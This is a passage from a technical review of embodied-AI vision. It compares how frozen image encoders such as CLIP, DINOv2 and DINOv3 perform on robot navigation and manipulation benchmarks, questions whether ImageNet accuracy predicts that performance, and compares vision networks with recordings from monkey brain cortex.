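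The agent also has to recognise the bed when it sees it. *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022) reports that agents trained only by reinforcement learning ended 45% of their RoboTHOR trials wrongly, and suggests that they had mistaken other objects for the target. This is a conjecture, since an agent can stop too early for other reasons. A related challenge, in which agents had to visit several objects in a set order, provides better evidence. In 2022 the winning method completed 60% of the trials with coloured cylinders but 40% with realistic household objects. Since the method was the same, the difference probably comes mostly from how hard the objects were to detect.

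### What the yearly challenges showed

Deitke and colleagues review 13 challenges from the annual Embodied AI Workshop between 2020 and 2022. In one that bears directly on the case for active vision, a simulated robot had to map every object of interest in a building, either while following a fixed route or while choosing its own movements. The highest map score was 0.39 out of 1, on a fixed route. Scores were typically about 0.06 lower when the robots chose their own movements. The teams had worked on building a map from given images and paid little attention to where the robot should look. An observer who can move has access to more information, as Aloimonos argued, but it also has to choose useful movements.

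In another challenge, the agent walked through a room, and the organisers then moved, opened or closed some of the objects. The agent had to restore the room from memory. The best score rose from under 1% in 2021 to about 15% in 2022. In an easier version, where the agent could see the original and changed rooms side by side, the best score rose from about 9% to 24%.

Researchers had begun to train agents in thousands of computer-generated houses and to use better encoders, and both changes contributed to the gains in the easier version. Early agents often had encoders with only three layers, a design that had worked for Atari games. Replacing these encoders with CLIP, which had learned to match photographs from the web with their captions, produced large improvements on several tasks. CLIP is another example of an encoder that helped agents act even though its own training involved no actions.

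System design also mattered. Some agents were single networks trained to turn images directly into moves, while others were modular, with separate parts for detecting objects, building a map and planning. Both types succeeded 60% of the time on object-goal navigation, but on ALFRED's household instructions the best modular agent scored 36.1% and the best single network 15.4%. On room rearrangement, the corresponding scores were 28.9% and 0.5%. These agents also differed in perception, but much of the gap on long tasks probably comes from memory and planning rather than vision.

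### Test suites for robot arms

RLBench and Meta-World, both from 2020, test object manipulation, which simulated navigation does not, using a robot arm that stays in one place. RLBench has 100 tasks, ranging from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray inside. Meta-World has 50 tasks and was designed to test whether a policy can learn many tasks, or use its experience of some to learn others faster. Majumdar and colleagues took their tabletop tasks, such as pressing a button and using a hammer, from Meta-World.

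The demands of these suites are almost the opposite of those of object-goal navigation. According to the comparison in *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each suite has a single scene, and a typical task involves only one or two objects. The arm has to locate a hammer's handle precisely enough to grip it, but doesn't have to search for the hammer or tell it from 20 other things on the table. An encoder could therefore score well on Meta-World with little ability to recognise objects in clutter.

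### Which kinds of visual input help

Some researchers used these worlds to find out what an agent needs to see. By the late 2010s, networks could learn to turn raw pixels directly into actions, so it was unclear whether separate work on vision problems such as estimating depth was still needed. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun tested this with three tasks: driving a car through the city in the game Grand Theft Auto V, riding a dirt bike along a mountain trail in the same game, and fighting enemies in a ViZDoom maze.

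One agent saw only the image. Others also received one or more maps of the scene, showing the distance to each point, the kind of thing each pixel belongs to, the motion of each pixel since the last frame, or, in the driving and riding tasks only, the colour of surfaces without the effect of lighting. The researchers first used exact maps taken from the game itself, to test whether completely solving a vision problem would help an agent act.

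The driving and riding policies learned to steer by copying the game's autopilot on 100 routes, the equivalent of about three and a half hours. The test used 40 routes in other parts of the game world, and a trial succeeded if the vehicle came within five metres of its destination without damage. With all the maps, the success rate roughly doubled on both tasks, and in ViZDoom the agent killed over 20% more enemies. Maps of distance and pixel labels helped most, and maps of motion and surface colour helped less.

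An exact map might contain information that the image lacks, so Zhou and colleagues trained a network to estimate the maps from the image alone. Agents given these estimated maps still did significantly better than agents given only the image. An agent with the same network but no training on the maps needed about ten times as much driving data to do as well. On routes from the training set, all three kinds of agent succeeded at least 94% of the time, so the maps mainly helped agents in new places.

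This supports vision research but doesn't settle which kind of vision test is best. Labelling every pixel as road, pavement or pedestrian is a form of classification that also records where each thing is, so the two most helpful maps supplied both parts of Marr's "what is where".

A year earlier, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) had compared whole encoders in *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*. They took 20 networks of the same design, all trained on the same collection of four million indoor images, but each for a different vision problem. One had learned to classify objects, another to estimate distance, and others to remove noise from images or to work out the layout of a room. The researchers froze the encoders and trained a policy on each by reinforcement learning for three tasks in the Gibson simulator:

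- finding a wooden crate
- exploring as much of a building as possible
- reaching given coordinates without hitting anything

The study used about 800 policies and 110,000 hours of processor time. The agents trained in one set of buildings and were tested in others. Agents that learned from raw pixels did well in the training buildings but were rarely better than agents without sight in new ones. Several of the frozen encoders did much better.

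The encoder trained to classify objects worked best for finding the crate, and the one trained to estimate distance worked best for exploring, perhaps because an explorer has to notice doorways. More generally, encoders trained to recognise things suited the search for the crate, while those trained on shape and space suited exploration. None of the 20 encoders was near the top for both tasks. Sax and colleagues found the same pattern in ViZDoom, so it isn't specific to one simulator.

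They recommend giving the policy several encoders at once. A set of four nearly matched or exceeded the best single encoder on each task. Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020) later extended the approach to manipulation in *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* and again found that such encoders helped policies cope with new conditions.

This experiment is unusually informative because the encoders all had the same design and training images. It counts against the idea that one score, even an embodied one, can rank encoders for every purpose. A researcher who tested only exploration would have rejected the encoder that was best at finding things. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a more accurate classifier makes a better searcher, because it varied what the encoders had learned rather than how well they had learned it. The crate also looked the same in every trial, so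 recognising it was easier than recognising any chair in any house.

### One benchmark for perceiving, reasoning and acting

By 2022 most visual functions had their own tests, and *Perceive, Ground, Reason, and Act* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 of them into one benchmark, G-VUE. Three tasks concern space: estimating depth, working out the camera's position, and reconstructing an object in three dimensions. Three connect images with words: matching captions to photographs, locating the thing a phrase describes, and labelling every pixel. Three require reasoning, such as answering questions about a picture. The last two are following R2R's written routes and moving objects with a simulated arm.

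Huang and colleagues froze seven encoders and trained a separate output network for each task. The table shows four of the tasks and the average over all 11. Higher scores are better in every column, but the columns use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Encoder and training | Pixel labels | Questions | Routes (SPL × 100) | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
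| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 18.8 | 47.5 | 42.6 | 32.2 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs without labels | 18.1 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 36.9 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50, photographs and captions (CLIP) | 22.3 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-50, first-person video with text | 5.0 | 41.2 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Transformer, 32-pixel patches, CLIP | 29.1 | 51.9 | 44.0 | 28.8 | 48.3 |
| Transformer, 16-pixel patches, CLIP | 35.9 | 51.7 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 51.4 |
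| Transformer, filling in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs | 26.3 | 48.5 | 43.7 | 38.0 | 46.9 |

The first two encoders have the same design and learned from the same photographs, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of training on labels. The encoder trained with labels did slightly better at labeling pixels and answering questions, while the one trained without them did better on the robot-arm task and at working out the camera's position. The two CLIP transformers differ mainly in the size of the patches they divide the image into. With the larger patches, the robot-arm score fell from 40.8 to 28.8, while the question-answering score hardly changed. Losing fine detail seems to hurt grasping much more than it hurts answering questions about a picture.

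Six of the seven encoders score within 1.4 points of one another on route following (R2R), although their pixel-labeling scores range from 18 to 36. Either all six provide enough visual information for R2R, or other parts of the system limit the score. In both cases, R2R is a poor test for choosing between them, even though the task is realistic.

The encoder trained on first-person video had the lowest average, although such video might seem suited to embodied tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that its training videos, which mostly showed hands at work, were too different from the benchmark's images. They also report that scores on most of the tasks are positively correlated across encoders. With only seven encoders, this is weak evidence, especially since the video encoder came last on nine of the 11 tasks, which alone would make the scores look correlated.

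### A thousand household tasks

Researchers had chosen all these tasks, often because they were convenient to simulate. Researchers also picked the 100 household activities in the original *BEHAVIOR* benchmark (2021), which included 500 demonstrations by people in virtual reality. For BEHAVIOR-1K, Li and colleagues asked the public what they wanted robots to do.

About 2,000 candidate activities for the benchmark came from official time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow. Then 1,461 people in the United States rated them online on a ten-point scale, with 50 ratings per activity. Tedious chores such as scrubbing the bathroom floor received the highest ratings, and playing games received the lowest. The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from the earlier version.

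Ordinary people also defined each activity as a set of starting conditions and goal conditions. A goal might be that the food is cooked and on a plate. Any arrangement that meets the goal conditions counts, so the robot can choose its own method. The activities take place in 50 scenes, including homes, restaurants and offices, with over 9,000 object models.

More than half of the activities would be impossible to simulate without liquids, cloth and other soft materials, so Li and colleagues built OmniGibson, a simulator that includes them. It still simplifies some processes. For example, dough turns into a pie when it reaches a certain temperature in the oven. The benchmark also leaves out any activity that involves other people.

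The survey makes BEHAVIOR-1K a better sample of useful work than its predecessors, but the activities weren't chosen for their visual demands. Scrubbing a floor well, for example, depends on pressure, reach and patience as well as noticing dirt. Li and colleagues tested three activities: putting decorations in a drawer, collecting rubbish, and wiping a table with a wet cloth. A policy that controlled the robot's joints directly from images never succeeded. A policy that could choose from ready-made actions such as "pick" and "place" succeeded in 48%, 42% and 77% of trials, respectively. Its visual input was effectively the same, but the control task was much easier. These figures also relied on a grasp that held automatically once the fingers touched the object, and all three fell to zero with realistic grasping.

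They repeated the rubbish task with a real robot in a copy of the simulated flat. The trained policy succeeded in about 40% of the simulated trials but in none of 26 real ones. When a person chose the actions, the real robot succeeded in about 22% of 27 trials. Failed grasps caused around 40% of the real robot's failures, whether the policy or a person chose the actions. Another 44% of the policy's real failures came from choosing the wrong action, because the real camera handled bright and dark areas differently and the tables' wood didn't look like that in the simulator.

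## Whether classification accuracy predicts navigation and manipulation

Looking up an encoder's ImageNet accuracy takes a minute, while training and testing a robot policy on it can take days. If ImageNet accuracy correctly ranked encoders by how well the resulting policies perform, researchers could skip much of that training and testing. The experiment by Sax and colleagues did not settle whether it does, but later researchers tested directly whether frozen encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy also gave higher success rates.

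### CLIP in simulated houses

Much of the early evidence that CLIP helps agents navigate comes from *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took existing agents for four tasks and replaced the encoder with a frozen ResNet-50, trained either on ImageNet's labels or, in CLIP's case, on 400 million captioned images. Their agents received only colour images, while many competing agents also received exact distances.

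| Task | Success with ImageNet encoder | Success with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object, RoboTHOR | 34% | 47% |
| Finding an object, Habitat | 13% | 18% |
| Reaching a point, Habitat | 94% | 97% |
| Rearranging a room, AI2-THOR | 3% | 8% |

To find out why CLIP did better, Khandelwal and colleagues fitted linear probes to both encoders to predict which objects were present, which part of the image each one was in, how many 25-centimetre steps the agent could take before hitting something, and whether an object was within reach. CLIP scored higher on all four. The largest difference was in locating objects, where CLIP scored 0.45 out of 1 and the ImageNet encoder scored 0.39. The researchers were surprised that CLIP also did better on free space and reach, since matching pictures with captions doesn't obviously teach geometry.

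Khandelwal and colleagues then added a smaller ImageNet encoder and a larger CLIP encoder, and plotted ImageNet accuracy against success at finding objects. Within each pair, the more accurate encoder had a slightly higher success rate. The difference in success between the ImageNet pair and the CLIP pair was larger, and accuracy didn't explain it. The more accurate of the two ResNet-50s did not have the higher success rate. They concluded that ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor guide and recommended probing encoders for information about objects and space.

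Four encoders are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that classification accuracy may track improvements among encoders trained in the same way and miss a bigger difference between training methods. CLIP was also trained on about 300 times as many images as the ImageNet encoder, so the comparison can't show whether its advantage came from the captions or from the variety of the images.

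### Seventeen tasks and no overall winner

Two years later, Majumdar and colleagues used CortexBench to look for one encoder that suited every kind of robot task. The encoders they tested included R3M, trained on first-person videos of people handling things, and MVP, trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs and video frames. The table shows success rates on four parts of the benchmark.

| Frozen encoder | Tabletop tasks | Finding a named object | Reaching a photographed place | Driving up to an object and picking it up |
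|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 96.0% | 22.7% | 30.6% | 33.2% |
| MVP, large | 87.5% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 65.4% |
| CLIP | 75.5% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Random weights | 0.5% | 19.2% | 42.1% | 10.8% |

Of the five trained encoders in the study, R3M came first on the tabletop tasks and last at finding objects, and CLIP did the reverse. R3M was worse at reaching a place shown in a photograph than an encoder with random weights.

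The table doesn't include ImageNet accuracy, but these results still limit how well it could predict success on these tasks. Accuracy ranks encoders in a single order, which can't match two tasks that rank them in opposite orders. At best, it could predict success on one kind of task, or average success across many.

Majumdar and colleagues tried to build an all-purpose encoder, VC-1, by training on ImageNet and more than 4,000 hours of first-person video. It beat the best earlier encoder by 1.2% on average but was not the best on every task. Larger and more varied training data improved average performance, but training only on the videos of people handling things worked best for picking up an object with a wheeled robot.

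### Twenty encoders under one policy

HIVE-Bench, the largest of these comparisons, came out in November 2026. Liang and colleagues trained policies on 20 encoders and tested each on 24 two-handed tasks, which at 150 trials per task makes 72,000 trials. The two halves of the benchmark differ in almost every respect:

- In RoboCasa, a humanoid with dexterous hands works in a kitchen and sees through a camera in its head. The policy learns from 1,000 demonstrations per task.
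- In RoboTwin, two arms with grippers work at a table and see through a head camera and one on each wrist. The clutter, lighting and textures change at random, and there are 500 demonstrations per task.

For each encoder, a single policy learns all 12 tasks in one half. It receives the instruction and the patches from every camera, but not the positions of the robot's joints. It starts with random numbers for the next 16 steps of movement and refines them over 10 or 15 rounds. In each round, a mechanism called attention lets it draw more heavily on some patches than on others, so it can use the patches around a drawer handle and largely ignore the wall.

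| Frozen encoder | What it learned from | Kitchen (RoboCasa) | Tabletop (RoboTwin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | Working out depth and camera position from several views | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| C-RADIOv4 | Imitating three other encoders | 34.8% | 45.2% |
| DINOv2 | Photographs without labels | 32.3% | 49.4% |
| DINOv3 | About 12 times as many photographs without labels | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP2 | Photographs with text | 29.1% | 44.2% |
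| DepthVLM | Images and text, then estimating distances | 18.5% | 53.7% |
| ViT | Classification labels | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| CLIP | Photographs with captions | 11.4% | 21.3% |

The only one of the 20 encoders trained purely on classification labels finished near the bottom on both halves. CLIP did well at finding objects in houses but came last on the kitchen tasks.

To test whether ImageNet accuracy predicts success, Liang and colleagues collected published linear-probe scores and found nine versions of their encoders with scores under one protocol. The rank correlation between accuracy and success was 0.07 in the kitchen and 0.38 on the tabletop. With only nine encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and both are well below that. But the sample is also too small to rule out that accuracy is a fairly good predictor. By a standard approximation, the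 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7 for the kitchen and from about −0.4 to 0.8 for the tabletop.

Comparing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, is more informative because the two have similar designs and come in matching sizes. DINOv3 does better on the usual vision tests. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the largest DINOv3 model scored 55.9 at labelling every pixel of an image, against 49.5 for the largest DINOv2, and reduced the error in estimating depth from 0.372 to 0.309. When Liang and colleagues compared versions of equal size, DINOv3 still led by 1.7 to 6.4 points at labelling pixels. But on the robot tasks it trailed DINOv2 by 1 to 9 points in the kitchen and by 19 to 22 points on the tabletop.

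The kitchen result needs some caution. When Liang and colleagues trained the DINOv2 policy three times from different random starts, its success rate ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, with an average slightly below DINOv3's single result. The tabletop gap is far too large for such variation to explain. DINOv3's coarser grid of patches doesn't explain that gap either, because DINOv3 was still 15 points behind when larger images gave it more patches than DINOv2.

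Results on a real two-armed robot agreed with the simulations. The robot had to put a cube in a drawer, place two cubes on a plate and grasp a stick, with 100 trials per task. The average success rate was 49.7% with DINOv2, 41.0% with DINOv3 and 17.0% with CLIP.

However, most of DINOv3's disadvantage disappeared when Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders along with the policy. On the tabletop, DINOv3's score rose from 30.4% to 48.6%, close to DINOv2's 51.6%. In the kitchen, with a separate policy for each task, it overtook DINOv2, 41.9% to 39.7%. DINOv3's better vision scores therefore didn't mean that this policy could easily use its frozen features, but the model was still a good starting point for further training.

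### What an average throws away

Averaging the patches of each camera view reduced DINOv2's success rate in the kitchen by more than two-thirds. When Liang and colleagues did the same with DINOv3, its success rate fell from 31.22% to 6.44%. The two encoders did worse with averaging in 23 of the 24 combinations of encoder and task.

Averaging features across an image can preserve the information needed to name an object but lose its location, which a robot needs to grasp it. Suppose an image has four patches, and the encoder gives each one a number for how much it looks like a mug. With the mug on the left, the numbers are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. With the mug on the right, they are 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. The average is 0.2 both times, so a classifier that outputs "mug" whenever the average is above 0.1 is correct in both cases. But a policy that receives only this average can't determine whether to move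 the arm left or right.

Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per patch, which also carry some information about the patch's position. So the average keeps traces of the layout, which may be why the robot still succeeded occasionally. But the robot has to choose between two handles a few centimetres apart, and they affect the average almost equally.

An ImageNet probe usually works from one summary of the whole image, such as the average of the encoder's patch features, so it may test a part of the encoder's output that a robot's policy doesn't use. The summary could improve without the patch features becoming more useful for grasping.

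Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a driving simulator. On a busy four-lane road, the agent with a frozen CLIP encoder did clearly worse than all the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that CLIP's output lacks spatial detail. But they gave this agent CLIP's single summary vector, while the agent with DINOv2 received all 256 patches, so the problem may be the summary vector rather than CLIP itself. Khandelwal and colleagues, whose CLIP agents did well, kept a seven-by-seven grid of features.

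### Reading the state of a scene from an image

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so researchers can check how much of that information an encoder keeps. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, turned this into a way to choose encoders. For each object they recorded its position, orientation, size and material, and for the scene as a whole the lighting, the angles of the robot's joints and the position of its hand. Then they scored each encoder as follows:

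1. The frozen encoder turns an image from the simulator into a grid of features.
2. For each object, a program averages the features inside a box drawn around it, and a linear layer predicts that object's position, orientation, size and material from the average.
3. A similar layer predicts the lighting and the robot's pose from a summary of the whole image.
4. For each property, the scores are rescaled so that the worst encoder gets 0 and the best gets 1. An encoder's final score is its average over all the properties.

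They also trained a policy on each of nine encoders with 50 demonstrations per task and ran 100 trials of every task. The tasks were all 50 Meta-World tasks, 24 kitchen tasks for a one-armed robot in RoboCasa, and ten tasks in SimplerEnv, which imitates the set-ups of two real robots, the Google robot and the WidowX.

The table gives the Pearson correlation r between success and five measures. ImageNet accuracy here is the accuracy of a classifier that labels each photograph according to the most similar training photographs. Shape bias is how much an encoder relies on outline rather than surface texture to recognise objects. For segmentation, a small network marks which pixels belong to which object, and for depth, it estimates distances. Both measures use images from the robot simulators.

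| Tasks | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Segmentation | Depth | State decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.59 | −0.91 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| RoboCasa | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| SimplerEnv, Google | −0.66 | 0.63 | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | −0.25 | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.48 | 0.69 |
| Average | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.75 |

With nine encoders, a correlation usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about 0.67, positive or negative. State decoding meets this threshold on all four sets of tasks, while ImageNet accuracy meets it on none. Averages near zero can mislead because some of them combine large correlations of opposite sign. For example, encoders with a stronger shape bias did much worse on Meta-World but tended to do better on the Google tasks, so testing shape bias on only one of these would have led to a wrong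 conclusion about the other.

Dong and colleagues also tested five of the encoders on a real robot arm, with tasks of putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes. The real success rates had a correlation of 0.71 with how well the state of the simulated WidowX scenes could be decoded from each encoder, although the real scenes had a different robot, different lighting and differently shaped objects. The correlation fell to 0.53 when they used states estimated from real camera images instead of the simulator's exact ones. These results are encouraging, but with five encoders and two tasks they could still be luck. State decoding also predicted performance on RoboCasa's navigation tasks, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.44 for segmentation and 0.17 for depth.

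### How far to trust the correlations

These studies compare few encoders, which weakens their case against using ImageNet accuracy. The nine scores that Liang and colleagues used to calculate their correlations are also not fully independent, because several belong to different sizes of DINOv2 and DINOv3. If DINOv3's training makes its frozen features hard for this policy to use, several of those scores would be lower for the same reason.

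Among the four sizes of DINOv2 alone, ImageNet accuracy correlated with success at 0.40 in the kitchen and 0.80 on the tabletop. Khandelwal and colleagues had similarly seen small gains within each of their pairs. Four models are far too few to prove anything. Segmentation performance on a standard set of photographs also had exactly the same two correlations with success, so the pattern may only mean that larger versions tend to be better at most things.

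The best encoders now have similar accuracy on ImageNet. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) gives linear-probe accuracies for the largest versions of four leading encoders: 86.3% for LingBot-Vision, 87.0% for DINOv2, 87.3% for SigLIP2 and 87.9% for DINOv3. A spread of 1.6 points can hardly predict differences in navigation or manipulation. Encoders with much lower accuracy may still make much weaker robots, but people choosing an encoder today are choosing between the strong ones, so ImageNet accuracy is little help to them.

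Results on Meta-World are more favorable to ImageNet. Over five training runs, Dong and colleagues got average success rates of 65.0% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 62.9% for a small ResNet trained on the same labels, and 56.2% for CLIP. They suspect that CLIP did worse because the cartoonish scenes are too unlike the web images it learned from. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) also reports that encoders trained on ImageNet labels performed competitively in a simulated kitchen as long as the scene looked as it had in training.

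These results show that training on ImageNet can produce a useful encoder, but not that ImageNet accuracy predicts usefulness. The third-best encoder in those repeated runs, at 62.6%, was trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. Encoders trained on the labels also have an advantage on any ImageNet test. If they suit Meta-World for another reason, such as their simpler training images, accuracy will look like a good predictor there without being the reason they do well.

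Rankings on Meta-World aren't stable between laboratories either. On five of its tasks, Majumdar and colleagues reported average success rates of 96.0% for R3M and 75.5% for CLIP. Dong and colleagues' results for the same five tasks average 52% for R3M and 69% for CLIP. The two groups used different sizes of R3M, and Dong's group trained one policy for all 50 tasks at once. If the ranking can reverse like this, no score measured beforehand could have predicted both results.

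All these correlations apply to frozen encoders, which many robot builders don't use. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024) reports that four frozen encoders trailed a small network trained together with the policy by an average of 42% across 16 combinations of task and policy. Fine-tuning can change the encoders' ranking as well as their scores, as it did for DINOv3 in the kitchen.

The evidence is therefore weaker than a correlation of 0.07 alone suggests. It shows that ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable basis for choosing between strong encoders, but not that recognition is useless to a robot. Separate groups working on navigation, single-arm manipulation and two-arm manipulation have all found cases where a robot performed worse with the encoder that had higher classification accuracy or better vision scores overall. Nobody has reported a reliable positive correlation across different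 kinds of encoder.

### Whether classification is at fault

Tests of spatial understanding mostly predict success on embodied tasks no better than classification does, which suggests that classification's neglect of space doesn't explain why it predicts poorly. Liang and colleagues checked ten published scores, including five for segmentation or depth and one for matching points between two views of an object. None correlated significantly with success on either half of the benchmark. The correlations for depth ranged from 0 to 0.18.

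The subject of the pictures can't fully explain these results. Those scores come from street scenes and photographs of furnished rooms, which look little like the view from a robot's head. But Dong and colleagues' segmentation and depth tests used images from the same simulators the robots worked in, and their correlations with the robots' performance still averaged close to zero.

State decoding predicts success better than anything else in the study, even though it uses fixed images and the encoder's output has no effect on what comes next. Passivity therefore can't be why the other tests predict success less well. State decoding differs from them mainly in covering many properties at once, including the robot's own pose. A depth map, for example, doesn't show which way an object is turned, and a segmentation score doesn't measure whether the encoder keeps track of the arm.

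Different tasks also depend on different properties. Dong and colleagues scored each property separately and found that scores for object size were among the best predictors of performance on Meta-World and RoboCasa. On the WidowX tasks, orientation was the best predictor and size was one of the worst. A test of one property will predict performance well where that property is the main limit, as segmentation did on RoboCasa, and poorly elsewhere. ImageNet accuracy shares this weakness with depth and segmentation scores, so replacing it with another narrow score would mostly change which tasks are poorly predicted.

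Encoder rankings on the kitchen and tabletop halves of HIVE-Bench agreed only moderately (correlation 0.43), and ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.38 with tabletop results. On the available evidence, an encoder's kitchen results are not much better than its ImageNet accuracy at predicting its tabletop results. The two correlations cover different sets of encoders, and both are uncertain, but they suggest that any single predictor has been modest so far.

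### Cheap measures and their failures

State decoding is the most promising quick measure. For a small encoder on Meta-World, it took about four minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 11 minutes for the ImageNet test and about 30 hours to train and test a full policy. An experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that the link between state decoding and success is more than a coincidence. They fine-tuned five encoders on Meta-World while training them to predict the state as well as to control the robot, and all five did better than with ordinary fine-tuning. CLIP, for instance, went from 76.5% to 80.1%, and the transformer trained on ImageNet labels from 68.3% to 74.0%.

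*Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024) reports that robots do better with encoders that capture the gripper and the objects involved in the task.

State decoding has failed too. On the WidowX tasks, it overrated the encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. That encoder's features were among the best for decoding the position and size of objects, which mattered little there, but poor for decoding the properties that mattered more. The method also requires the true state, which is easy to get in a simulator but hard to get for a real sink full of dishes. Liang and colleagues ran a narrower version on HIVE-Bench, decoding only the robot's pose from the image. Encoders with lower errors tended to succeed more often, but the rank correlations, −0.39 in the kitchen and −0.62 on the tabletop, were weaker than the results of Dong and colleagues would suggest.

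Their probe for the robot's intended movement was the best predictor of success on the tabletop, with a rank correlation of −0.75, but in the kitchen the correlation weakened to −0.47, which could be chance. A simple statistic of the patches predicted success better in the kitchen, where encoders whose features changed gradually from one patch to the next tended to succeed more often. Its correlation with success was 0.68 in the kitchen but only 0.34 on the tabletop.

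None of these measures always predicts how success changes when a single encoder is varied. The largest DINOv2 had a lower movement error than the medium-sized one but also a lower success rate. When Liang and colleagues took features from a middle layer of two vision-language models instead of the last layer, the movement and pose errors on the tabletop fell, but success barely changed.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the movement probe could save a laboratory from training a policy on every encoder. The laboratory would train policies only on the five encoders with the lowest probe errors and keep the best. On the tabletop this would have worked well, giving 53.2%, compared with 53.7% for the best of all 20 encoders and an average of 50.5% for the best of five chosen at random. In the kitchen, with a separate policy for each task, the best of the probe's five would have reached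 only 32.6%, below the average of 36.3% for the best of five chosen at random.

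## What comparisons with brains and animals show

Monkeys, chicks and people have visual systems that serve both recognition and action, so researchers also judge vision models by comparing them with animals. Early comparisons supported classification as a test, because the networks that classified objects best were also the best at predicting activity in the brain's recognition pathway. Newer networks do not follow this pattern, and most of the brain recordings come from animals that were only looking at pictures.

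### Predicting how a neuron responds

The recognition pathway ends in the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, scored networks against IT and against V4, an earlier stage of the pathway, in four steps:

1. Two macaques watched 2,560 grey pictures of objects such as cars, faces and chairs, pasted onto natural backgrounds in random positions and sizes. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, about 50 times in all, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4.
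2. The network processed the same pictures, and the researchers saved the numbers from one of its layers.
3. For each site, they used some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of those numbers that came closest to the recorded firing rate.
4. They applied the same weights to the remaining pictures and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual firing rates. The median over all the sites gave the score for the region.

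This is a linear probe that predicts a firing rate instead of a label. It can succeed if some weighted sum of the network's units behaves like the neuron, even if no single unit does. Neurons respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model couldn't predict their responses exactly. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the score by the highest value that the noise allows.

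### The early link with classification

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, applied this kind of test to thousands of small networks. Among about 2,000 networks with randomly chosen designs, accuracy at sorting objects into eight categories correlated at 0.55 with how well the network predicted IT. The correlation was 0.78 among another 2,000, which came from an automatic search for accurate designs that used no brain data. The most accurate of these predicted IT as well as networks the researchers had selected for predicting it.

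Researchers then built a larger network that matched people's accuracy at recognising objects. It predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* also reported that models more similar to IT were better at telling animate from inanimate things, with correlations of 0.75 for human IT and 0.68 for monkey IT.

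These results supported the case for classification. If training a network to classify objects makes its internal activity resemble IT, then the need to recognise objects probably helped to shape IT. A classification score would then measure something that the brain evolved to do, as the theory of core object recognition holds.

But Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical model that contained only the category of each picture. It predicted IT responses better than chance but significantly worse than their network did. IT therefore responds to more than category, and the network matched IT well partly because it carried information that a classification score doesn't measure.

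### The reversal above 70%

Schrimpf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and an overall score for how closely the networks matched visual areas V4 and IT and the pattern of people's mistakes. They found no significant correlation among networks with at least 70% accuracy.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported that the relation between ImageNet accuracy and how well networks predict IT had turned negative. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the analysis to hundreds of networks. On the Brain-Score recordings, the best predictions of IT improved until networks reached about 70% on ImageNet, where they explained about half of the variation, and then got worse as accuracy rose further.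 EVA-02, the accurate 2023 classifier from the recent ImageNet audit, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suspected that the newer networks were using different parts of the image. They had collected data from an online game, ClickMe, in which players highlight the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object. For each network, they calculated which pixels most affected its answer and compared these with the players' highlights. The best match, a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, captured about half of the variation in the highlights. More accurate networks matched the players less well, and some relied on background textures or watermarks.

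This decline can be avoided. In 2023 Linsley's group trained six networks to classify ImageNet photographs while also giving weight to the parts that players had highlighted. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. In 2025 Linsley and colleagues proposed training networks in changing environments that they can interact with. They expect this to produce more human-like vision, but acknowledge that smaller efforts of this kind have had mixed results.

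### How solid the reversal is

Some of the evidence comes from very few pictures. In 2023, Linsley's group added recordings of 95 neurons from two monkeys, which saw 14 photographs each. The neurons were in areas chosen because they respond to faces. The monkeys looked at many points in each photograph, which gave thousands of measurements, but 28 photographs can't represent everything an animal sees.

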